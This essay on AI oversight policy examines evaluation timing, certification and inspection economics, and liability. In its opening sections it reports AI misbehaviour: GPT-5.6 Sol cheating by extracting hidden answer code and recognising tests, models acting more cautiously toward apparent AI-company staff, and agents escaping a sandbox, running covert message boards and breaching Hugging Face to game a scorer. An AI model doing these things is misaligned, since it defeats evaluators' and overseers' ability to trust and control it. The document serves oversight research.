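METR (2026) received the final version of GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI announced in June 2026, as well as a version without the usual restrictions and the model's private reasoning. OpenAI also answered questions about incidents inside the company. In return, OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve METR's report. METR said it had changed none of its conclusions at their request. But OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion that relied on confidential information, so METR warned the public not to treat the work as formal oversight.

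Developers normally decide when outside assessments happen. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, says its members bring in assessors "at the times and depths most likely to produce meaningful test signals". It recommends giving them only the minimum information they need. Lawrence Chan, formerly of METR, told Axios that evaluators have to stay on good terms with companies because access is voluntary, and that this leads to short test periods and limited access. A government can also influence the timing, as the White House did with GPT-5.6.

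### Approvals just before a deadline

A law could guarantee evaluators a minimum period, but lawmakers who worry about delay usually want a maximum too. Drug regulation offers some evidence of a maximum's effects. Since 1992, American drug companies have paid fees to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which in return has aimed to decide on their applications by set dates. In *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems*, Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn (2008) compared how safe new drugs proved on the market when the FDA had approved them in the two months before a deadline and when it had approved them at other times.

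FDA drug approvals bunched in the weeks before the agency's deadlines. Drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline had 5.5 times the odds of later leaving the market for safety reasons, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.3 to 27.8. They had 4.4 times the odds of receiving the FDA's most serious warning (1.2 to 20.5) and 3.3 times the odds of the manufacturer dropping at least one dosage form (1.5 to 7.5). The intervals are wide because few drugs had these problems.

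FDA officials challenged the study in the same journal that year, arguing that the data contained errors and that the differences were not statistically significant once they corrected the errors. *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay, Moffitt and Nall, 2012) again found more safety problems among drugs approved just before a deadline.

Neither study could assign deadlines at random. Difficult applications may take reviewers closer to the deadline, and the drugs involved may be more dangerous regardless of the timing. Drug withdrawals and medical device recalls also reflect only the problems that someone noticed. Even so, the studies give reason for concern about AI, where the proposed time limits are much shorter. The FDA's targets were six months for urgent drugs and ten or twelve for the rest, while the voluntary American framework for AI allows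 the government up to 30 days with a model.

### Tests that stopped a release

One failure can show that a model is unsafe, but thousands of passes can't prove that it is safe, so tests are good at catching faults that happen often. In September 2026, OpenAI shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, after the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests (Reuters, 2026, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*).

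OpenAI gave up a planned launch of its newest model over a problem that no customer had yet experienced, which is good evidence for checking before release. It is weaker evidence for outside certification, because OpenAI's own staff ran the tests and its managers could have released the model anyway. A certifier with the power to refuse approval would have mattered most if the managers had wanted to release it.

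### Models that recognise a test

A model may also behave better when it detects a test. METR saw GPT-5.6 Sol reason about the evaluation it was in, and Chan told Axios that models are learning to recognise when someone is evaluating them. If a model behaves better whenever it is tested, more tests of the same kind will not show how it behaves with customers.

Krywko reports that researchers at Transluce, a non-profit lab, gave models the same tasks in August 2026 while varying who seemed to be asking. The models' behaviour differed little on average, but they gave more cautious answers to people they took for employees of AI companies. Older models sometimes wrote in their reasoning that they had recognised the person. Newer ones no longer do, so the change in behaviour is harder to detect.

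Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies, would sample a model's work in settings that show no signs of a test. This is easiest during ordinary use, after release or inside the company. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, objects that this does not let anyone anticipate new problems.

### Tasks that no longer measure the model

METR summarises a model's ability as a time horizon, which is the time a skilled person would take on tasks that the model completes half the time. To calculate a horizon, METR needs some tasks that the model fails, and by February 2026 it was running out of them. It estimated a horizon of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours (Lee, 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*).

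GPT-5.6 Sol was also difficult to evaluate because it cheated more often than any public model METR had tested in the same way. In one task, it extracted hidden code that contained the expected answer. The estimated horizon was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure, 71 hours if it discarded those attempts, and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR considered none of these figures reliable. It still concluded that Sol could not fully automate AI research, based partly on the long-term trend and partly on other test scores supplied by OpenAI, the developer it was evaluating.

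METR published a harder set of tasks in November (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026). *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that the set includes much longer tasks and some that require judgement. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful. The old ceiling was therefore a limit of one set of tasks, and evaluators can raise it. But the new tasks appeared nine months after Opus 4.6, and companies had released several stronger models by then.

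Better tests can also be expensive. Chris Canal, who runs the evaluation company EquiStamp, told Axios that a harder test of hacking ability would need unpublished software flaws. Each flaw can cost $50,000 to $100,000, and the Russian and North Korean governments are bidding for them too.

### The breach of Hugging Face

Even a perfect test just before release would have missed the best-known AI accident of 2026. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke out of their isolated environment and into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of the attack to an internal research model that the company never intended to release. OpenAI had reduced the safeguards to measure what its models could do. GPT-5.6 Sol also took part, but METR estimated that it accounted for only about 5% of the agents involved.

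Warning signs had appeared weeks earlier. On 12 May, during training, an agent left a note for other agents on a shared server, although OpenAI meant them to work separately. An internal team noticed some of this activity later that month. On 27 June, a monitoring tool alerted the company to agents using an improvised message board, but the staff on call decided the test did not need to stop, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

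The agents' activity brought the server down on 4 July. OpenAI's security team rebuilt it and removed the weaknesses it knew about, and the tests resumed. Within days the agents had a new message board. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, but OpenAI did not connect the agents to it until 20 July.

METR published its report on GPT-5.6 Sol on 26 June, the same day that agents gained administrator access to the shared server. METR was somewhat reassured by the incidents OpenAI had detected and disclosed, because they suggested that the company would probably also notice worse behaviour. It cautioned that an ordinary pre-release evaluation could not confirm this without deep access to the company's systems. The breach made this caution seem more justified than METR's expectation that OpenAI would notice worse behaviour.

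Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, argues that release is no longer the important barrier, because a capable model with bad aims would do harm during training or internal tests. He and some other evaluators want outside testing to begin during training. The breach partly supports them. OpenAI later found that unauthorised communication between agents had increased during a training run, so an outsider with access to the records, such as an embedded evaluator, might have seen it too. But OpenAI's own staff saw parts of the problem without recognising how serious it was, and an outsider could have made the same mistake.

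Freedman and Hadfield (2026) point out in *AI labs shouldn't be allowed to grade their own homework* that Anthropic's models had broken into three companies months before anyone noticed, and that the public learned of it only because Anthropic reviewed its records and chose to disclose what it found. Freedman's organisation, Fathom, promotes independent verifiers, so he has an interest in the conclusion. But waiting until after an incident produces evidence only if somebody detects the incident and discloses it.

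### Six days inside OpenAI

OpenAI let outsiders investigate the breach. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR worked with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to control AI systems. They planned to spend two days at the company, but OpenAI invited them back twice, and they spent six days there in all. They took no payment, but their analysis used about $400,000 worth of free computing on OpenAI's models.

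METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. Many had received tasks that were impossible to complete as instructed, so they looked for ways to cheat. They already had the answers they needed but believed the scoring system would check how they had obtained them. They broke into Hugging Face mainly to learn how that system worked. OpenAI's version of the scoring system had no such check, so the agents could have passed without the attack.

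A test designer would have struggled to predict this chain of events, which supports the view that much of what matters appears only in use. The inquiry also shows how much an investigator's conclusions depend on access. The team started with about 285 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning, then received many more on its third visit, bringing the total to about 1,300. It substantially revised and expanded its report as a result. The team interviewed nine researchers but could not question the main model, which OpenAI had locked away.

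Three people had far too much material to read, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse it, even though that model had taken part in the attack. The model made errors that they did not notice for some time, and it tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents it was studying. They found no case of it lying to them but could not rule that out.

OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report, but METR said the report disclosed every omission important to its conclusions. The team also admitted that concern about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in future had affected some drafting and redaction decisions, though it stood by its main findings.

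The agreement limited the inquiry to seven questions, mostly about what the agents did and why. It excluded OpenAI's safeguards, its handling of the incident and its planned remedies. METR has separately called for investigations that trace such behaviour to its causes in training and examine whether the developer's fixes would work. The Decoder reports that these could take weeks or months. A certifier deciding on OpenAI's next model would most need the findings of such investigations, but a company that releases a new model every few months may not want to wait for them.

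## How the date of a check changes the developer's effort

A check can make a model safer even when it reveals little, because a developer that expects one may take more care beforehand. The developer's response depends on how much the result matters to it and how far care can change that result. Care here means any effort that takes time or money and makes a product safer, such as longer testing or tighter security.

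### A worked example

In this example with made-up numbers, a developer can spend 10 on care, which raises the chance that its product is safe from 0.6 to 0.9. Nobody outside the company can see whether it spent the money. It will take care only if it expects to gain more than 10 by doing so.

Suppose a certifier judges the developer's plans and issues a certificate before work starts. The developer then has its reward before it has to carry out the plans, so taking care would cost it 10 and gain it nothing.

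Now suppose the certifier tests the finished product instead. The test passes 90% of safe products and 60% of unsafe ones, and a pass is worth 100 in extra sales. Care raises the chance of a safe product by 0.3, so it raises the chance of passing by 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09, from 78% to 87%. The developer therefore gains 0.09 × 100 = 9 in expected sales by taking care, which is slightly less than the care costs.

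A penalty after release can work better. Suppose the developer must pay 100 if someone discovers that its product is unsafe, and that 80% of unsafe products are discovered. Because the penalty comes later, the developer counts it at only 70% of its face value. The expected benefit of taking care is then 0.3 × 0.8 × 0.7 × 100 = 16.8, which is enough to make care worthwhile. But if the developer has only 50 to lose, the benefit falls to 8.4, and the developer will not take care.

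| Arrangement | What care gains the developer | Does it cover the cost of 10? |
|---|---|---|
| Certificate issued on plans | 0 | No |
| Test before release | 9 | No |
| Penalty of 100 after release | 16.8 | Yes |
| Penalty limited to 50 by the developer's assets | 8.4 | No |
| Test and limited penalty together | 17.4 | Yes |

The last row assumes that the developer releases the product even if it fails the test. If a failed test keeps the product off the market, the penalty matters only for unsafe products that pass. The combined gain then falls to about 14, which still covers the cost of care.

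Small changes would reverse some of these results. If the test passed 55% of unsafe products instead of 60%, the developer would gain 10.5 from taking care, and the test alone would be enough to encourage it. If courts were so slow that the developer counted the full penalty at only 40% of its value, the gain from care would be 9.6, and the penalty would not be enough. An early check therefore encourages care when the test is good at telling safe products from unsafe ones, while a late penalty does so when it is likely, reasonably quick and small enough for the developer to pay.

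The example omits harm that happens before anyone detects the problem. Even a careful developer's product is unsafe one time in ten, and people may be hurt before a court acts. The developer can ignore that harm unless it has to pay for it, but a regulator must consider it when deciding whether to approve a product, wait or withdraw it.

### The over-certification trap

Developers also decide how much care to take after passing a check. Marinovic, Skrzypacz and Varas (2018), in *Dynamic Certification and Reputation for Quality*, modelled a firm that can buy a certificate as often as it likes. Customers cannot see the firm's quality or how much it spends on quality. They pay according to its reputation, meaning how likely they think it is that quality is high.

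In the model, a firm's quality stays high or low until a random shock resets it. The new quality is high if the firm is taking full care when the shock arrives, and low if it is taking no care. Care today therefore affects quality for some time, but a newly certified firm can neglect quality for a while before customers find out.

Suppose customers expect a good firm to renew its certificate whenever its reputation falls to a certain level. Its reputation falls over time only if customers believe it is neglecting quality. If they believed it was taking care, its reputation would stay high, it would never need to renew, and without a future check it would have no reason to take care. The only consistent outcome is that a certified firm stops taking care and its reputation falls until it renews.

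If a good firm doesn't renew its certificate when customers expect it to, they conclude that its quality has dropped. The firm therefore has to keep buying certificates, and the fees use up most of the value of a good reputation. Marinovic and colleagues call this an "over-certification trap". Cheaper certificates make the trap worse for the firm, because customers then expect it to buy more of them.

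The trap can cost a firm most of its expected profits, as one of the article's numerical examples shows. If we take the example's unit of time to be a year, a firm with a perfect reputation earns 1 a year, full care costs 0.1 a year, and a certificate costs 0.1. Shocks arrive every two years on average, and the firm discounts future income at 5% a year. In the best outcome without a common standard, the firm renews its certificate about every six weeks. Just after certification, its expected future profits are worth 0.3, compared with 1.8 if certificates did not exist.

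An industry standard can prevent this by fixing the renewal date. Customers no longer think worse of a firm for not renewing early, and a certified firm that misses its date loses its place in the programme. The firm then has a reason to take care throughout, because it wants to pass the next check and keep a valuable reputation.

The best interval between checks, τ, satisfies e^(−(r+λ)τ) × (V − c) = k/λ, where V is the value of a certified firm, c the price of a certificate, k the yearly cost of care, λ the yearly rate of shocks and r the discount rate. The left side is the value of high quality to the firm just after certification. It falls as the next check gets further away, because the reward comes later and a shock is more likely to arrive first. An interval that is too long lets the firm neglect quality after it passes, and one that is too short wastes money on certificates.

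With the same numbers, the formula gives an interval of about eight years and a firm value of 17.8, close to the 18 the firm would be worth if customers could see quality for free. The interval depends on how often shocks arrive, so eight years is not a guide for AI. If shocks arrived every three months on average instead of every two years, the formula would give about 19 months.

Marinovic and colleagues also find that a standard should usually treat new firms differently from established ones. If certification is cheap, a new firm that fails should get another chance. If it is expensive, the best standard may give the firm only one chance, because the threat of exclusion encourages care with fewer checks. But this sometimes shuts out a careful firm that was unlucky.

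Real certification programmes have some of these features. Accreditation of American health maintenance organisations, a type of health insurer, lasts three years and costs $30,000 to $100,000. In 1990, the board that certifies American medical specialists began requiring recertification every ten years. When it shortened the interval to two to five years in 2014, more than 20,000 doctors signed a petition to return to ten. The case resembles over-certification, but doctors might also resent extra exams that improved their work.

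A voluntary market for AI certificates could fall into a similar trap if customers came to expect a new certificate with every update. Developers would pay for each one, but the certificates might do little to encourage care between updates. Expiry dates and agreed triggers for a new check could prevent this if the whole industry used the same ones.

### Announced and random inspections

One disadvantage of a fixed date is that the firm knows when to prepare. In *Random Inspections and Periodic Reviews*, Varas, Marinovic and Skrzypacz (2020) studied a regulator that pays for inspections and chooses when they happen. The firm's income again depends on its reputation, and each inspection reveals its true quality to the public. The regulator wants the firm to take full care at all times.

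If T is the time until the next inspection, the firm takes full care when the average value of e^(−(r+λ)T) is at least k(r+λ)/λ. A distant inspection gives the firm less incentive because the firm discounts the future and quality may change before the inspector arrives. Under a fixed schedule, the firm has the least reason to take care just after an inspection. The regulator has to set the interval short enough to motivate full care even then, so the incentive is stronger than it needs to be for the rest of the cycle.

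Under random inspections, the next visit is equally likely on every day, so the incentive stays the same. In another of the article's examples, shocks arrive once a year on average, care costs 0.2 a year and the discount rate is 10%. To encourage the same care, the regulator would have to carry out fixed inspections about every 1.4 years but random ones only every 3.2 years on average, which is fewer than half as many.

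Fixed dates are better when the regulator mainly needs information. An inspector who visits at random may return after a week, when there is little new to learn, or stay away while a dangerous fault develops. Varas and colleagues give aircraft safety as an example, because finding a fault can prevent a crash. The Federal Aviation Administration requires some aircraft checks every 400 to 600 flight hours.

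When both aims matter, the best policy can combine scheduled and random inspections. The regulator leaves a firm alone for a set period after each inspection. When that period ends, it inspects some firms immediately and moves the rest into a pool for random inspection. Random inspections become more attractive as inspections get more expensive or care gets more costly for the firm.

Varas and colleagues cite a field study in which firms that received random safety inspections from the American workplace regulator had 9.4% fewer injuries than uninspected firms. This is good evidence that inspections can reduce injuries, but it does not show that surprise inspections work better than announced ones, because the study compared inspection with no inspection.

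Other models reach different conclusions about timing, depending on what effort achieves. *Should the Timing of Inspections be Predictable?* (Ian Ball and colleagues, 2023) models a worker on a long project who can speed up a breakthrough or delay a breakdown by working harder. Periodic inspections are best if effort mainly speeds up the breakthrough, and random ones if it mainly delays the breakdown. Much of the work on AI safety is meant to prevent breakdowns, which favours random inspections.

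Wagner and Knoepfle (2021), in *Relational enforcement*, show that inspections on a fixed schedule can achieve the highest possible compliance when the regulator also encourages firms to admit violations. The regulator suspends inspections while a firm reports that it is out of compliance. For AI, this depends on developers noticing their own failures, which can take time. OpenAI took days to connect its agents to the attack on Hugging Face.

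### Air pollution on unmonitored days

American air-quality monitoring provides unusually good evidence on predictable schedules. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) lets many monitoring sites measure particulate pollution, such as soot, on only one day in six, and it publishes the dates a year ahead. The EPA uses the results to decide whether a county meets the national standard. A county that fails can face stricter rules for factories and lose federal money for roads.

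In *Unwatched Pollution* (Zou, 2021), the economist Eric Zou used satellite data to compare pollution on the monitored day of each six-day cycle with pollution on the other five days. The data covered the areas around 1,193 sites in 563 counties from 2001 to 2013. Because the six-day cycle moves through the week, monitored days fall on weekdays and weekends alike, and a regular difference between monitored and unmonitored days is hard to explain by anything except the schedule.

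Pollution was 1.6% higher on average on unmonitored days than on monitored days, about the same as the difference between weekdays and weekends. The gap was more than 7% when a county's pollution in the previous month had exceeded the level of the annual standard. The gap almost disappeared when recent air quality had been good. Polluters and local officials seem to have made an effort on monitored days mainly when the county was at risk of failing.

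Zou also looked at places where the schedule gave nobody a reason to cheat:

| Monitoring arrangement | Difference between scheduled and other days |
|---|---|
| One day in six | 1.6% |
| One day in three | Less than 0.3%, not statistically significant |
| Every day | No detectable difference |
| One day in six, for hazardous pollutants with no standard to meet | No detectable difference |
| One-day-in-six sites that later closed | About 2.1% before closure, none afterwards |

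The monitoring sites that closed provide especially persuasive evidence, because closure removed the reason to cut pollution on particular days while the area and its industries stayed the same. After closure, pollution rose on the days that would have been monitored and changed little on other days. This suggests that polluters had briefly cut their emissions on monitored days without shifting them to other days.

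Local governments may have helped. When cities expect bad air, they can issue public warnings asking people to drive less and save energy. Zou found that cities were 10% more likely to issue a warning on a monitored day. Monitoring seems to have affected about 100 of the 6,232 warnings.

The satellite measured all the air between the ground and space, once a day at about 10:30 in the morning, so its readings give only a rough picture of what people breathed. The average effect was also small. But the study provides strong evidence that people respond to a predictable check, and respond most when they are close to failing it.

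More frequent monitoring reduces the problem but costs more. In 1993, the EPA estimated that a site cost about $21,000 a year to run one day in six and $41,000 to run every day. Zou estimated that the cheaper schedule saved about $12 million a year across 600 sites. Monitoring one day in three seemed to remove most of the gap, although he also found signs of cheating at some of those sites that had no daily monitor nearby.

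An AI company could similarly exploit an audit date by tightening a filter, postponing a risky experiment or telling staff what to say. It would struggle to improve its security for only a week if that meant replacing its computers or hiring experts. Announcing audits in advance is therefore less of a problem for parts of a company that change slowly than for those managers can change quickly.

A pollution monitor can't measure emissions from a day when it was switched off, but an AI auditor can examine past days if the developer keeps complete logs. The auditor can arrive on a known date and still check a randomly chosen day from months earlier. *Certified Safe* suggests secretly choosing which tests to repeat, which has a similar effect and also works without a surprise visit.

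### Gaps in the record

Logs discourage bad behaviour only if the company cannot leave out the worst days. Mu, Rubin and Zou (2021), in *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring*, tested whether local governments stop measuring pollution when they expect it to be bad. They first studied a Jersey City monitor that officials were suspected of switching off during a 2013 traffic jam. They found that it took 33% fewer samples on days with pollution warnings.

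Zou explained on the podcast Resources Radio that if a plant in the American programme for reducing acid rain provides too little data, the regulator fills the gaps with the plant's highest recent values. The plant therefore has no reason to withhold data from days when its emissions are high, and Zou said that compliance with the data requirements was very high.

Auditors could apply the same principle to AI, much as Brundage and colleagues recommend when a company refuses access. If logs are missing, an auditor might assume that the agents behaved as badly during the gap as in the worst recorded week. This would be harsh on a company that lost data by accident, but a company that knew the rule would take more care to keep backups.

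### Subsidies and penalties tied to safety

So far, the developer's reward for care has come from customers or from avoiding a penalty, but a government could also pay developers to be careful. *Roles for third parties in promoting safe AI innovation*, a summary of a paper by Robert Trager, Nicholas Emery-Xu and a co-author, compares ways to do this. In their model, developers race to build advanced AI and divide their resources between safety and performance.

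The government could subsidise only safety research, subsidise all of a developer's spending if an auditor certifies that it will reach a set level of safety, or penalise a developer that falls short. In the model, each of these policies generally improves safety more than a subsidy for computing power that the developer can use as it likes. The subsidy that requires certification and the penalty can be much more effective than the subsidy for safety research, and can achieve more for the same money.

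A likely reason is that if a government pays $10 million towards safety research, the developer can cut its own safety budget and spend the savings on performance. Making the subsidy depend on reaching a set level of safety makes this harder. The developer has to meet that level after it receives the money, because a company that was safe before might become more reckless with a larger budget.

The result depends heavily on what the auditor can know. In the model, the auditor examines spending plans and decides whether they will make the developer safe enough. In the worked example, a certificate based on plans did not encourage the developer to take care afterwards, because it could ignore the plans once it had the certificate. The government could avoid this by paying in instalments and checking the spending before each payment.

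A poor test also makes a certified subsidy expensive. In the worked example, care cost the developer 10 and gained it only 9 from the test. A bonus of just over 11 for every pass would make care worthwhile, but a careful developer would collect it 87% of the time, so the government would pay almost 10 on average to close a gap of 1. If the government could confirm that the developer had spent money on care, it could instead pay just over 1 towards that cost.

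A penalty of just over 11 for failing the test would encourage the same care without costing the government anything. But a careful developer would still fail 13% of the time and pay about 1.4 on average. Developers would object to this, and some might avoid the test if it were voluntary.

Developers might nevertheless accept penalties if their competitors faced them too. The summary compares an AI race to a prisoner's dilemma, in which every company would prefer that all were careful, but each is tempted to cut corners while the others are careful. A penalty that removes this temptation can leave everyone better off, but only if it covers every serious competitor, including those in other countries.

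### Which assumptions fit AI developers

The assumption that quality persists fits a company's habits better than its AI models. A good security team and an honest reporting culture usually last for years, so an occasional check can encourage managers to maintain them. But a new model or a weaker filter can change a product's safety in a day. The developer also chooses when to make these changes, whereas in models of certification, shocks to quality arrive at random. These differences support extra checks after major changes, since a developer could otherwise make such changes just after a scheduled inspection.

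The models assume that a better reputation for quality brings in more money. With the numbers used above for the over-certification trap, no schedule of certificates would help unless at least 11% of the firm's potential revenue depended on its reputation for safety. Below that, the firm would neglect safety even if customers could observe it perfectly. Customers may not pay that much for safety when the danger is mainly to other people, in which case fines, liability or conditions on public contracts would have to provide the incentive.

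Both certification models also assume that an inspection reveals quality perfectly. AI tests are much less accurate. If customers initially think a developer is 75% likely to be safe, the test from the worked example would on average move that estimate to 78% for a safe developer and 66% for an unsafe one. A perfect test would move it to 100% and zero. A developer therefore gains less from being safe at the time of inspection when the test is less accurate.

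Developers often do not know how safe their own models are. This is a problem for the model of voluntary certificates, which assumes that a firm knows its quality and buys a certificate only when quality is high. It matters less for the model of inspections, where Varas and colleagues show that their condition for full care is the same when the firm cannot observe its own quality, because the firm still knows that care will improve its chances.

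Varas and colleagues' main model leaves out fines and outside news, both of which AI developers face. They expect limited fines to make fixed inspections more attractive, because fines already provide some of the incentive to take care. They also find that when bad news is more likely to emerge about low-quality firms, inspecting a firm more after such news often makes sense. That supports extra audits after an incident, provided the news becomes public.

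Finally, a regulator has to keep its promise about how often it will inspect. This is easier when it oversees thousands of restaurants, because anyone can count the inspections each year. But only a few companies build frontier models. If a regulator inspected six developers at random, each about once every three years, it would average two inspections a year, but by chance it would carry out none in about one year in seven. Developers could not easily tell such a year from one in which the regulator had quietly cut back. An independent body could draw the dates in secret and publish them afterwards, so everyone could see whether the inspections had taken place.

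## Whether checks before release and remedies after it work better together

In the example of a developer choosing how much care to take, a test before release and a limited penalty after it together made care worthwhile, though neither did alone. Since the 1980s, economists have studied when such combinations help. Their answers depend mainly on whether companies can pay for the harm they cause and whether anyone can still stop that harm once a product is in use.

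### Why liability may need a safety rule

The law and economics scholar Steven Shavell compared liability with safety regulation in 1984. A company usually knows more about its product than the regulator who writes the safety rules, and it will use that knowledge to choose its precautions if it must pay for any harm. According to *Approval regulation and learning, with application to timing of merger control* (Ottaviani and Wickelgren, 2023), liability falls short in Shavell's model only because some companies cannot pay what they owe and some victims never sue.

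An example with made-up numbers shows how a rule can help. A basic safeguard costs each of two companies 3, and an upgrade costs another 7. At the safer company, the basic safeguard prevents 9 of expected harm and the upgrade prevents nothing more. At the riskier company, the basic safeguard prevents 40 and the upgrade another 30. The regulator cannot tell the companies apart, and victims recover 30% of their losses.

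| Policy | Safer company installs | Riskier company installs | Harm prevented minus cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liability alone | Nothing | Both | 60 |
| Rule requiring the basic safeguard | Basic | Basic | 43 |
| Rule requiring both | Both | Both | 59 |
| Basic rule plus liability | Basic | Both | 66 |

Under liability alone, the safer company does nothing, because spending 3 would save it only 2.7 in damages. The basic rule requires that company to act, and liability gives the riskier company a reason to do more than the rule requires.

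In 1990, Charles Kolstad, Thomas Ulen and Gary Johnson added another reason for combining checks before release with remedies after it. A company cannot be sure how much care a court will later consider reasonable, so it may take too little or too much. A well-chosen safety rule can correct this. In *Regulation with Experimentation*, Henry, Loseto and Ottaviani (2018) summarise both works as showing that a mix works better when companies can escape lawsuits or courts are unpredictable.

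Both conditions apply to frontier AI, since a developer could cause far more damage than it can pay for and the industry has no settled standard of care. But these arguments are about how much care companies take, not what a regulator should do when nobody yet knows whether a product is safe.

### What the power to withdraw changes

Suppose a product has a 70% chance of benefiting society by 10 and a 30% chance of harming it by 30. If nobody can withdraw the product, its expected value is 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 30 = −2, so a regulator should refuse it. If the regulator can withdraw a harmful product soon enough to limit the harm to 9, the expected value is 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 9 = 4.3, so the regulator should allow it. If the harm is irreversible, withdrawal does not reduce it, and the regulator should again refuse the product.

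The withdrawal need not be very quick. In this example, release is worthwhile as long as withdrawal keeps the loss below about 23.

Now suppose the regulator can first run a test that passes 90% of good products and 20% of harmful ones.

| | Without the test | With the test |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody can withdraw the product | 0, because the regulator refuses it | 4.5 |
| Withdrawal limits the loss to 9 | 4.3 | 5.8 |

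Society does best with both a test before release and the power to withdraw a product afterward, but each is worth less when the other is available. The test is worth 4.5 to society when nobody can withdraw the product, but only about 1.5 when the regulator can. If the test cost 2 to run, it would be worth running only on products that nobody could withdraw.

Ottaviani and Wickelgren study the same choice without a test. In their model, a regulator decides whether to allow an activity that may help or harm society. If the regulator allows it, everyone learns its value, θ, after the first period. Stopping it at that point costs k, and the second period counts n times as much as the first. The regulator stops the activity if the future harm, −nθ, is greater than k.

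The regulator should refuse the activity at the start only if its expected value is negative and k is above a threshold. Ottaviani and Wickelgren show that this threshold rises when the second period matters more or when the possible outcomes are more spread out around the same average. Greater uncertainty can therefore be a reason to allow a release, because the regulator can keep a product that turns out unexpectedly well and stop one that turns out badly.

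This conclusion does not hold for an AI model that anyone can download, because the regulator cannot stop its use later.

### When reopening a decision backfires

The power to withdraw a product can also discourage its developer from releasing it. Suppose a product earns its developer 1 in each of two equal periods. There is a 70% chance that the product is good, in which case it is worth 10 per period to society. There is a 30% chance that it is harmful, in which case it does society 12 in harm per period. Withdrawing it after the first period would cost the developer 10.

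If the regulator will withdraw a harmful product, the developer expects to earn 1 + 0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 10 = −1.3, so it never releases the product. If the regulator promises not to reopen its decision, the developer expects to earn 2, and society's expected gain is 6.8. The regulator might do even better by keeping its power to withdraw the product and compensating the developer. A payment of 4.4 after each forced withdrawal would persuade the developer to release the product.

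Ottaviani and Wickelgren also consider a regulator's promise to withdraw products only when the harm is especially serious. The promise is hard to enforce because outsiders can see whether the regulator has reversed an approval but not exactly which standard it used.

In this model, the threat of a later review deters a useful activity only if the company expects to gain less from it than society does. Some medical uses of AI might meet this condition, but a frontier developer that expects billions of dollars in revenue is harder to deter. Ball's safe harbour is a similar promise that courts would not hold a certified developer liable for later misuse. By this reasoning, the promise is worth making only if the threat of lawsuits would otherwise keep useful models off the market.

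A company may also make its product harder to withdraw. Ottaviani and Wickelgren give the example of Facebook, which bought WhatsApp in 2014 with regulators' approval and later began to integrate the two services, making a break-up harder. An AI developer could similarly build its model so deeply into hospital software that switching it off would endanger patients. A regulator could guard against this by approving the model only on condition that hospitals keep a working alternative.

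The prospect of review can improve a company's behaviour too. In one version of the model, only the company knows how beneficial its activity is, and the regulator has to judge this from what the company does. A company that has merged with a competitor might keep its prices low to show that the merger has cut its costs. But it has no reason to keep them low once the review is over. Polluters similarly cut emissions mainly on monitored days.

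### When to use approval, withdrawal or liability

In Henry and colleagues' model, a company pays for tests before releasing a product, and everyone sees the results. The company abandons the product once it looks bad enough, or releases it once it looks good enough. Use after release provides more evidence, and the product leaves the market if that evidence is bad enough. An unregulated company earns the same from good and bad products, so it would skip the tests, release the product immediately and never withdraw it.

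The government can make the company pay for each day a harmful product is on sale, order the product's withdrawal, or require approval before release while keeping the power to order withdrawal later. Even when the government requires approval, the company decides when to give up testing.

The best choice depends on how much of a good product's value the company keeps. Suppose a good product is worth 10 a year to society, a harmful one costs society 30 a year, and the company earns 4 a year from either. Under full compensation, the company would pay 34 a year for a harmful product and so lose 30, the same as society. But it would still earn only 4 from a good product, so it would abandon some products too soon, release others too late and withdraw them too early.

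A charge of 16 a year would correct the timing of withdrawal. The company would lose 12 a year on a harmful product and earn 4 on a good one, each 40% of society's loss or gain. But it would still pay the full cost of testing, so it would give up on promising products too early and release others after too little testing.

| How much of a good product's value the company keeps | Best policy in the model |
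|---|---|
| All of it | Full liability alone |
| Most of it | Approval and withdrawal on the terms best for society, plus some liability |
| A small share | Approval and withdrawal on lenient terms, with no liability |

Combining all the tools is therefore best only in the middle case. In that case, a company that does not pay for the harm its product causes will keep testing a poor product for too long in the hope of approval, and liability discourages this. When the company keeps only a small share of the value, it already tests too little, and liability would make that worse.

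Henry and colleagues argue that existing regulation broadly follows this pattern. Ordinary products face lawsuits but need little approval, aircraft face both lawsuits and an approval process, and drugs face clinical trials but few lawsuits. The pattern fits only loosely, because drug approval in the United States is strict, with drugs taking an average of 12 years to get from preclinical testing to approval. They reply that checks on drugs after approval are weak, and that research subsidies may allow stricter approval.

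American courts have not settled on one answer. In *Riegel*, the Supreme Court limited patients' lawsuits over federally approved medical devices. A year later, in *Wyeth v. Levine*, it let patients sue drug companies over federally approved drugs.

The model fits AI products that cause steady, small losses better than it fits catastrophes. It assumes that the company can pay the charge and that harm stops when the product leaves the market. If the harm comes as a single disaster, a fixed payment afterwards gives the company no reason to withdraw the product, as Henry and colleagues acknowledge, and the government would have to order the withdrawal.

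### A regulator that acts only after launch

In *Regulation and responsible innovation* (2026), Figueroa, Guadalupi and Lemus model a regulator that cannot investigate a product until it is on the market. Before then, only the company can look for harm, and doing so takes resources away from developing the product. They cite OpenAI's former team on long-term risks, which was supposed to get 20% of the company's computing power but did not.

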